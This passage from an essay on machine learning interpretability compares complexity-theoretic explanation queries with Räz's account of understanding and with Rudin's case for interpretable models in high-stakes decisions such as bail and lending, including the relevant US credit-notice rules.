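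The experiment also doesn't confirm the complexity results, even though the rankings look alike. Working out one output takes one run of the model, and a "what if" question takes at most two. Both tasks are in P for networks, trees and linear models, so all three families would rank equally on them under c-interpretability. Participants found networks harder because the calculation had more steps, whereas the queries in the complexity results are hard for networks because the number of inputs to consider can grow exponentially. An experiment closer to the theory would have participants find a sufficient reason or a minimum change.

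Operation counts and complexity classes also measure a tree's difficulty differently. The operation count depends on the length of one path, whereas the time limit in the complexity results depends on the size of the whole tree. With a good index, someone could follow one applicant's path through the huge tree for a majority vote among 21 features, although nobody could read the whole tree. An operation count has the advantage that it can grade a single model, which c-interpretability cannot do.

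The study treats its two tasks as a lower bound. It argues that a model should not count as locally interpretable if people cannot do them, but success doesn't prove that they understand the model. A participant could follow "a yes, b no, c yes" to the correct answer without realising that b was irrelevant. A "what if" question about b would show that changing it leaves the decision the same for this applicant. But to know that a and c guarantee approval, the participant would have to consider all eight combinations of b, d and e. With 20 features besides a and c, there would be more than a million combinations.

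### Understanding linear models and trees

Räz is concerned with understanding the whole function a model computes, which is different from understanding a single prediction or being able to calculate it. He draws on philosophical accounts of grasping a representation. Jaakko Kuorikoski and Petri Ylikoski emphasise the ability to reason about a representation, manipulate it and infer what would happen if something were different. Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks emphasise the ability to anticipate its qualitative consequences without calculating them. By their standard, someone who has to work through every step to know what a model will do does not yet understand it.

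Both simple forms of the lender's policy allow this kind of understanding, but of different things. A reader can see immediately from the equation that c is worth twice as much as d, whatever else the applicant has, and from the tree that the lender refuses anyone with neither a nor b. Working out either fact from the other form takes some calculation.

Räz looked for a mathematical property that could explain why people find both linear functions and small decision trees easy to understand. Linear functions are smooth and continuous, but a small tree's output can jump at the edge of a region, and can rise and fall as a feature increases. The only functions that belong to both families are constants, which give every input the same output. He concluded that understanding a function through an equation and understanding it through a division of the inputs into regions are different paradigms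 of interpretability.

He then considers whether a more general type of model could unite the two. Multivariate adaptive regression splines (MARS) are built from pairs of functions such as max(0, x − t) and max(0, t − x), which are flat on one side of t and rise on the other. A learning algorithm adds these pieces together and may multiply pieces that use different features. People can then rearrange the result into a sum of parts that depend on one feature, parts that depend on two, and so on, and can plot and inspect the parts with one or two features separately. Neural networks use the same pieces, called ReLU functions, so whether people can understand a model depends on how it combines them.

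MARS has features of both linear models and trees, but it doesn't remove the difference between them. It chooses a final model by balancing accuracy against a penalty for complexity. One part of the penalty is for the number of variables, which is how simplicity is measured in a linear model, and the other is for the number of splits, which is how it is measured in a tree. According to Räz, no theory determines how many extra variables are as bad as one extra split. Users have to decide this on practical grounds.

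He identifies four things that affect how well people can understand a function:

- the number of input features;
- the size of the model;
- how irregular the effect of a single feature can be;
- how many features interact, and how complicated their interactions are.

Counting how many features interact does not give a single scale of interpretability. More interaction can make a model harder to understand, since people can plot the joint effect of two features but not of five. But the lender's small tree combines up to five features on a path and is still easy to follow, because the interaction takes the form of a sequence of yes/no tests. An additive model with no interactions may have curves that are much harder to describe. Räz thinks that trade-offs of this kind make it difficult, and perhaps impossible, to give each model a single degree of interpretability.

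Unlike Lipton, Räz doesn't conclude from this that the term is ill-defined. Mathematicians use different methods to prove different theorems, but they can still check whether a particular proof is correct. Similarly, he argues, we can say clearly what people understand about a particular linear model or tree without one measure for both. If he is right, no single complexity class or operation count can measure interpretability in general, although each may measure something that contributes to it.

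His four dimensions still allow some comparisons, because a model that is worse than another on all four is harder to understand however one weighs them. Räz places deep neural networks at the low end of all four, because people usually apply them to inputs with many features, and because they have many parameters and complex interactions. Trees and linear models can't be ranked this way, since either can be simpler in one respect and more complicated in another. In the complexity results for the four original queries, networks likewise never rank above trees or linear models, and neither of those two ranks above the other overall.

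However, the two rankings do not cover the same networks. Räz's reasons apply to the large networks that people use for tasks such as image recognition, and a network with five inputs and three hidden units is neither large nor high-dimensional. The complexity results apply to the family as a whole, not to that particular network. Räz's analysis covers only models that predict a continuous quantity, and he leaves yes/no classification for later work. His claims about linear models therefore apply to the lender's score, but not directly to its decisions.

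## The argument for using interpretable models in high-stakes decisions

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* is about decisions such as bail, medical treatment and loans, where a wrong prediction can do serious harm. Rudin's argument for using inherently interpretable models in these decisions, instead of explaining black boxes, rests on four premises:

1. High-stakes decisions need explanations that are true to what the model computes.
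2. People cannot rely on post-hoc explanations of black boxes for this.
3. Inherently interpretable models supply such explanations themselves.
4. These models usually cost little or no accuracy.

Rudin says interpretability is domain-specific and can't have a single definition. She doesn't define it by how much computation a query takes. Usually, an interpretable model has a form restricted to make it useful to someone or consistent with what experts know about the domain, for instance that paying off a debt should never lower a credit score. For data in tables, the restriction is often sparsity, meaning few features or rules, because people can handle only about seven items at once.

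Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. It draws on more than 130 factors. Rudin compares it with a rule list that an algorithm called CORELS learned from records in Broward County, Florida:

1. If the person is 18 to 20 and male, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
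3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On the Broward County data, the two have similar rates of true and false alarms.

COMPAS is an odd example of a model too complicated to understand, because experts designed it by hand and Rudin believes it would count as interpretable if the company published it. The complexity results have no bearing on secrecy, since every explanation query takes the full model as part of its input. COMPAS is therefore at least as good an argument for publishing models as for simplifying them.

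### Why the explanation has to be true to the model

One of Rudin's reasons for using interpretable models is that people often have to combine a prediction with facts the model lacks. COMPAS does not include the seriousness of the current crime. Judges are supposed to consider it themselves, but many may not know it is missing. Anyone who reads the interpretable model's three rules can see that they leave out the current crime.

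Another reason is that people make mistakes when they enter data. Rudin calculates that if each of 130 entries has a 1% chance of being wrong, more than half of all surveys contain an error. If errors are independent, the figure is about 73%, compared with 3% for a list that uses only age, sex and prior offences. Many of these errors would not change the prediction. A sufficient reason identifies answers that guarantee the prediction, so errors in the other answers could not change it. If twelve answers are enough, a defendant's lawyer only needs to check those twelve to know that correcting the rest would not change the prediction.

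Complexity theory can help only with whether true explanations are available. It can't establish that a judge or a lender owes anyone a true explanation, because that depends on what people in those positions are responsible for.

### Explanations of black boxes

Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a second model that imitates a black box. She argues that the explanation must be wrong somewhere, because if it imitated the black box perfectly, nobody would need the black box. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong in 10% of cases, and the user doesn't know which ones.

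This argument doesn't apply to explanation queries, because an explanation of one decision can be true without reproducing the model. For example, "Your answers to a and c guarantee approval" is exactly true of the lender's rule but falls far short of reproducing it. Such an explanation may, however, take too much computation to find. The queries are intractable in the worst case for neural networks and for ensembles of unlimited size, and solvers already struggle with networks of modest size. This supports the second premise better than Rudin's own argument does. It explains why people who want to explain large networks settle for methods without guarantees, but it doesn't show that the resulting explanations are misleading.

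Rudin also objects that an explanation may use features that the black box does not. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in the model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend only on age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data.

An exact sufficient reason avoids this mistake if it has to hold for every combination of features. Changing a feature that the model ignores never changes the prediction, so that feature can always be dropped from the reason. The mistake is possible again if the reason only has to hold for realistic combinations. Suppose a model uses only feature p, and everyone in the population with q also has p. Then q guarantees the same prediction as p in every realistic case, so q can count as a sufficient reason even though the model never uses it.

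Marques-Silva reports an experiment on how often explanations fail when nothing guarantees that they are correct. It tested Anchor, a popular tool that looks for a set of features that settles a prediction whatever the values of the other features. Anchor generated explanations for the predictions of boosted trees, and a logic-based program then checked whether each set was a sufficient reason for the prediction.

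| Dataset | Not sufficient | Sufficient, with unnecessary features | Sufficient, nothing unnecessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| lending | 3.0% | 0.0% | 97.0% |
| adult | 80.5% | 1.6% | 17.9% |
| compas | 84.4% | 1.7% | 13.9% |
| rcdv | 99.4% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| german | 99.7% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

Anchor does badly on four datasets and well on the fifth, so a user can't assume it will do well or badly. The test is also strict, since it counts exceptions that no real person would match. Marques-Silva acknowledges this and says that later work that accounted for which combinations are plausible found less negative results on average.

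The experiment also shows that intractability isn't the only reason people use such tools. The logic-based program could analyse these boosted trees exactly, so exact explanations of the same predictions were possible.

Exact explanations would not meet all of Rudin's objections. She shows two nearly identical heat maps of the pixels a network attends to in a picture of a dog, one as evidence that it is a husky and the other that it is a flute. A sufficient reason for an image is also a set of pixels, and even a provably correct one doesn't show the user what the network does with them. But she grants that rough explanations can be useful. Researchers found that a network for reading X-rays was picking up the word "portable", which described the equipment and not the patient. Rudin thinks an interpretable model, or even a black box with an explanation, would have exposed the problem.

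### Explanations from the simple model itself

Rule lists are as hard to explain as neural networks in the complexity results, but those results are about lists of any length. Rudin's favourite example has only three rules and few features, so a reader can find exact reasons for its predictions by eye. All three rules predict an arrest, so any rule a person meets is a sufficient reason for that prediction, whatever the order of the rules. When the list predicts no arrest, a sufficient reason has to exclude all three. For a woman of 30 with one prior offence, her age and record together do this, and so do her sex and record.

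Model size therefore supports the third premise more than model family does. The finding that best fits Rudin's view is that computing reasons and minimum changes is fixed-parameter tractable when the number of rules is limited. Her case for sparsity doesn't require ranking trees above networks.

She doesn't always ask for a small model, however. In an appendix she considers a lender who has to justify only refusals and who refuses an applicant if at least one of these conditions holds:

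- a short credit history and at least one bad past trade;
- at least four bad past trades;
- at least one recent delinquency and a high percentage of delinquent trades.

Even with hundreds of such rules, the lender only has to show the applicant one that applies, because that rule is a sufficient reason for the refusal.

The same applicant may ask what to change, a question that is NP-complete for rule sets of unlimited size. An applicant who meets both the second and third rules but is told only about the third might clear the delinquency and be refused again. The lender's explanation gave a true and complete reason for the first refusal, but it didn't tell the applicant everything they had to change to get a loan.

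Rudin criticises minimum changes as explanations of black boxes because the easiest change differs from person to person. One applicant would rather save money, while another would rather find a better job. The lender would have to ask each applicant how much effort each change would take, and the answers might change once they tried. Simple models have this problem too. An applicant to the original lender who has only d and e scores 2. Adding a alone is enough, but if a takes ten months of effort, b four and c three, adding b and c is quicker.

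Once changes have different costs, sorting the weights no longer finds the best answer for a linear classifier. The task becomes a knapsack problem of gaining enough points at the lowest total cost, which is NP-hard if the numbers are large. The task stays easy for a decision tree, because the pass from the leaves to the first test can add up costs as easily as it counts changes. So a small and sensible revision of the query breaks the tie between linear classifiers and decision trees in favor of trees.

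Some of the restrictions Rudin lists would make certain explanations easier to compute even for a neural network. Suppose a network's training ensures that a "yes" answer never counts against an applicant. To check whether some answers guarantee approval, one sets all the others to "no" and runs the network once, since no other completion can do worse. Dropping answers one at a time then takes n runs to find a reason with nothing unnecessary in it. Minimum change remains NP-complete, because the museum network, which accepts any arrangement of guards that covers every corridor, already meets this restriction. Marques-Silva lists models with this property among those that programs can explain efficiently.

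Rudin also counts as interpretable some models that would probably not qualify under the complexity definition. One is a network that recognises birds by comparing parts of a picture with parts of training pictures, such as a typical sparrow's head, and adding up the similarities. She considers this a real explanation because the network uses that sum to reach its answer. But a deep network still computes the similarities. A user learns that the network scored two heads as similar, but not what made them similar, and nothing in the design makes questions about the individual pixels easier to answer.

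### Whether simple models are less accurate

The complexity definition doesn't take accuracy into account. Explanation queries are about what a model outputs, whether or not those outputs are correct, so a family of models could rank first on every query and predict no better than chance.

Many researchers assume that accuracy and interpretability pull in opposite directions. Rudin reproduces a chart of this trade-off from a 2016 funding announcement by DARPA, the US defence research agency, and points out that its axes have no units and that no data lie behind it. She argues that for data in tables, with meaningful features, simple and complex methods usually perform about equally well. Her evidence includes several cases:

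- In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The most accurate models the team eventually found were sparse ones, because being able to read the models helped them correct the data.
- In a 2018 contest, FICO asked entrants to build a black box that predicted credit default and then explain it. According to Rudin, interpretable models did as well as black boxes on FICO's data. An additive model that she and her colleagues built won one of the prizes.
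- Studies of recidivism found standard machine learning methods and interpretable ones about equally accurate.

Rudin and Carlson (2019) claim in *The Secrets of Machine Learning* that one can "pretty much always" find an accurate interpretable model. They accept that deep learning performs best in computer vision, where the raw features are pixels.

Much of this evidence comes from projects in which Rudin took part. The comparison with COMPAS is also weaker than it looks, because COMPAS isn't a trained model, and an interpretable model that matches it might still be less accurate than a trained black box. The other recidivism studies are more relevant. A difference of 1% isn't always small, since for a lender with a million applicants it amounts to 10,000 decisions.

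Rudin warns that researchers tend to publish comparisons in which their new method wins and to put less effort into tuning the methods they compare it with, which exaggerates the advantage of complex models. Advocates of simple models could be tempted to do the same. Rudin accepts that some high-stakes application may need a black box, but writes that she has not come across one.

#### Many equally good models

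She has a theoretical reason to expect that accurate simple models exist, based on what she calls the Rashomon set, the set of all models whose accuracy is close to the best. If this set is large and varied, it probably includes a simple model. Suppose a lender's best model is wrong for 20% of applicants, and the lender would accept an error rate of 22%. Any simple model that disagrees with the best one on at most 2% of applicants is then good enough. So is a simple model that disagrees this little with any other model whose error rate is 20%. The more such models there are, and the more they differ, the more likely it is that a simple model is this close to at least one of them.

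Rudin developed the argument with Semenova and Parr in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019). They define the Rashomon ratio as the share of a family's models that are in the Rashomon set, and give conditions for proving that a simpler good model exists before looking for it. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) argues that noise in the data makes such a model more likely to exist. Loan repayment is noisy because it depends on illnesses and layoffs that no application form records. Across 19 datasets, the Rashomon ratio fell as the researchers allowed trees and linear models to become more complex.

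A high ratio means that a large share of the simple models are good, but the best of them may still be less accurate than the best complex model. The proofs also depend on assumptions about how well simple models approximate complex ones, and these can fail for a given family. For example, no short tree reproduces a majority vote among 21 features, although a linear rule can express it in one line. This doesn't contradict Rudin's premise, which requires only that one interpretable family fit the data.

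Simple models also have an advantage on new cases. Rudin and Carlson give a standard bound for a family of N models trained on n cases. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model in the family satisfies

error on new cases ≤ error on training cases + √[ (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ].

A model that takes twelve binary digits to write, about as many as the lender's sum, is one of 4,096 possible models. With 10,000 training cases and δ = 0.05, its error on new cases is at most 2.4 percentage points above its training error. For a network that takes a million digits, the same formula gives a limit of 589 percentage points, which is too loose to show whether the network will predict well or badly.

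The bound and the complexity results both depend on the length of the written model, but for different reasons. The bound depends on length because there are few short models, so few could have fitted the data by luck. It does not depend on whether questions about the model are easy to answer.

Rudin suggests two laws. One would forbid black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. The other would only require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The second seems the better place to start, since organisations with no stake in simple models would produce the evidence needed to apply the first.

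### The cost of finding a good simple model

A small, accurate model may exist and still be hard to find. Rudin states the task as choosing the tree, or other logical model, that minimises

(share of training cases it gets wrong) + λ × (size),

where the size might be the number of leaves. The number λ is the loss of accuracy one would accept to make the model smaller by one leaf.

If the training data are the lender's 32 possible applicants, the ten-leaf tree makes no errors. A six-leaf tree that follows the majority of a, b and c misclassifies two applicants, the one with only a, d and e and the one with only b and c. The ten-leaf tree has the lower total at λ = 0.01 (0.10 against 0.0625 + 0.06 = 0.1225), but the six-leaf tree has the lower total at λ = 0.02 (0.1825 against 0.20).

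The museum's guarding problem can be used to prove that finding the best tree is NP-hard. The proof uses one training record for each corridor, labelled "approve", with a "yes" for the junctions at the corridor's two ends and a "no" for the rest. It also uses one record labelled "refuse", with every answer "no". In any tree that fits all the records, each corridor's record has to leave the path of the "refuse" record, and it can do so only at a test of one of that corridor's two junctions. Guards at the junctions tested on the path would therefore cover every corridor.

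Conversely, if a set of junctions covers every corridor, a chain of tests on those junctions fits the data. So the smallest tree that fits has one more leaf than the number of guards the museum needs. For a small enough λ, this tree also minimises the formula, so a fast algorithm for finding the best tree would also solve the guarding problem quickly.

So training a simple model may use up some of the computation saved in explaining it. This can still be worthwhile, because a lender trains a model once and may explain it thousands of times. Training, like explanation, also usually takes less computation than the worst case. In under a minute, CORELS found its three rules and proved that no other list scored better on its version of the formula. It uses theorems to rule out large groups of lists at once, and data structures to avoid repeating work.

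RiskSLIM, another algorithm that Rudin describes, finds scoring systems, which are linear models with a few small whole-number weights. If each weight is between −10 and 10, there are about 3 × 10²⁶ possible systems for 20 features. RiskSLIM usually finds the best system, or nearly the best, within minutes if the number of features is moderate. A doctor who worked with Rudin's group had spent months trying to build such a score by hand. The small weights also help with explanation, because they make counting completions quick, which makes all four of the original queries tractable.

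Older methods build a decision tree quickly, one test at a time, without searching for the best one, but Rudin says the result may use 200 conditions where five would do. A tree that large lacks the sparsity that was the reason for choosing it. She also admits that interpretable models take more of experts' time, and that many organisations have no analysts trained to build them. She considers these smaller problems than using a flawed model for a high-stakes decision.

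### What a lender has to tell a refused applicant

The complexity rankings change with the query, and in practice which query matters often depends on the setting. In *Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2020) complain that most explanation methods have generic goals and no definite user. They sort the uses of explanation in public policy by who needs the explanation and why.

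In US lending, the law states what a refused applicant must hear. Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes its text. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender must give the applicant specific reasons for a refusal, or notice of the right to ask for them. It isn't enough to tell applicants that they failed to reach the qualifying score. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official interpretation, adds several details:

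- The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored.
- The lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason.
- No fixed number of reasons is required, but more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.
- The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of residence" is enough, without adding that the period was too short.

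The first of these comes close to Rudin's requirement that explanations be true to the model. An explanation like ProPublica's, which relied on a factor the score may not use, would not meet it. But the last is much weaker than her requirement.

The comment accepts two ways of choosing the reasons when a lender uses a scoring system. Both look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below an average. One uses the average of all applicants, and the other uses the average of those who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. For the applicant with only a and d, if all 32 kinds of applicant are equally common and the second average covers those who score exactly 6, the results are:

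| Feature | Applicant's points | Average, all applicants | Shortfall | Average, applicants who just pass | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 4 | 2 | none | 2 | none |
| b | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| c | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| d | 1 | 0.5 | none | 0.5 | none |
| e | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The notice would list b, c and perhaps e. These are also the three answers in the applicant's minimum sufficient reason, but the two lists don't always match. Under the rule 4a + 4b + 2c + 2d + e ≥ 6, an applicant with only a loses 4 points on b, 2 each on c and d, and 1 on e. A lender who lists four reasons would include e, even though it never affects anyone's decision and no sufficient reason needs to mention it.

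The notice also does not have to tell applicants what to change. The applicant with a and d needs only e, which has the smallest shortfall and is therefore the factor most likely to be left off a short list.

The Shapley value of the score comes closest to what the regulation requires, and none of the four original queries matches that requirement. In an additive model, a feature's Shapley value is its points minus its average points, so comparing an applicant's points with the average for all applicants ranks the factors by Shapley value. A computer can calculate this immediately for a linear or additive model. A neural network has no separate points for each factor, so neither accepted method applies to it directly. The comment allows any other method with substantially similar results, but it doesn't define "similar" for a model without points.

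In 2022, the CFPB issued a circular about refusal notices when lenders use complex algorithms. The agency withdrew it on May 12, 2025, according to the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*. The agency has also amended Regulation B, effective July 21, 2026, according to Mondaq's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026). National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* lists core changes about discrimination, the discouragement of applicants and special lending programmes, but none about the reasons for a refusal.

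Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* that from January 1, banks in Colorado must show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them a loan, and let them correct mistakes. Meeting this requirement doesn't involve an explanation query, because a bank can list a model's inputs without analysing the model. The task is therefore equally easy for trees, linear models and networks. Sparsity still matters, because a customer is more likely to find a mistake among three entries than among 130.

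For lenders, US law gives some support to additive models, but that is because the accepted methods were written with point scores in mind. It gives no particular support to trees.

### Rival recommendations

One alternative is to keep the black box and explain it exactly. Marques-Silva argues that where trust matters, people should use neither Shapley values nor explanation methods that ignore a model's internal workings. He would replace them with explanations that a program proves correct. Solvers can often produce these for random forests and boosted trees, and when they do, the second premise of Rudin's argument fails. A lender whose boosted trees predict better than any simple model could keep that accuracy and still give each applicant a reason that is proved correct. This isn't yet possible for large neural networks.

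Rudin's other concerns partly count against this. A proven reason for one decision doesn't let a judge see the whole model or notice that it leaves out the seriousness of the crime. The judge could ask the solver more questions, but would have to think of them first, whereas a judge reading three rules on a page could notice the omission without looking for it.

Marques-Silva also wants programs to explain simple models, because the path through a decision tree often includes unnecessary tests. He rejects the reply that redundancy does no harm in a small tree, arguing that if redundancy were acceptable, one might as well list every feature as the explanation. That doesn't follow, because one extra condition among five is a smaller fault than a list of 130 factors. He and Rudin both appeal to the small number of items that people can keep in mind, but she concludes that models should be small,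 while he concludes that explanations should be. A lender can do both by training a small tree and having a program remove the unnecessary tests from each path before the applicant sees it.

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, doubts Rudin and Marques-Silva's assumption that people make better decisions when a recommendation comes with a good explanation. He reviews experiments in which explanations made little difference to decisions, although he notes some exceptions. Some people followed wrong recommendations, others ignored correct ones, and many paid no attention to the explanations. In one study, explanations with no useful information still made people more confident. Miller argues that interpretable models have the same problem, so replacing a black box with three readable rules might not improve a judge's decisions if the judge doesn't read them.

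In some of these experiments, researchers made participants commit to a decision before they saw the machine's. This slightly reduced their reliance on wrong advice, but it didn't significantly improve their performance, and participants liked it least.

Miller proposes that the machine present evidence for and against each option the decision maker names, instead of recommending one. A doctor who suspects one of two illnesses would see which symptoms and test results favour each, and would then make the diagnosis. He recommends this for medium- and high-stakes decisions where a person is accountable and has time to think. It would suit a bail hearing better than a lender that handles thousands of applications a day. He presents it as a framework with a research agenda, and the evidence he reviews supports his criticism of recommendations more strongly than his claim that the alternative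 works.

If he is right, the model's form still matters, but the user needs to learn something different from it, namely how each fact bears on each option. A scoring system shows this directly, since every point counts for or against an option, whereas a decision tree shows only the path the case took.

The proposal would also change the explanation a lender must give a refused applicant. Under the CFPB's comment, when a person decides by judgment, the reasons must come from the factors in the applicant's record that the person actually reviewed. A loan officer who refused a loan after weighing a model's evidence would have to explain their own decision, and querying the model could not provide that explanation.
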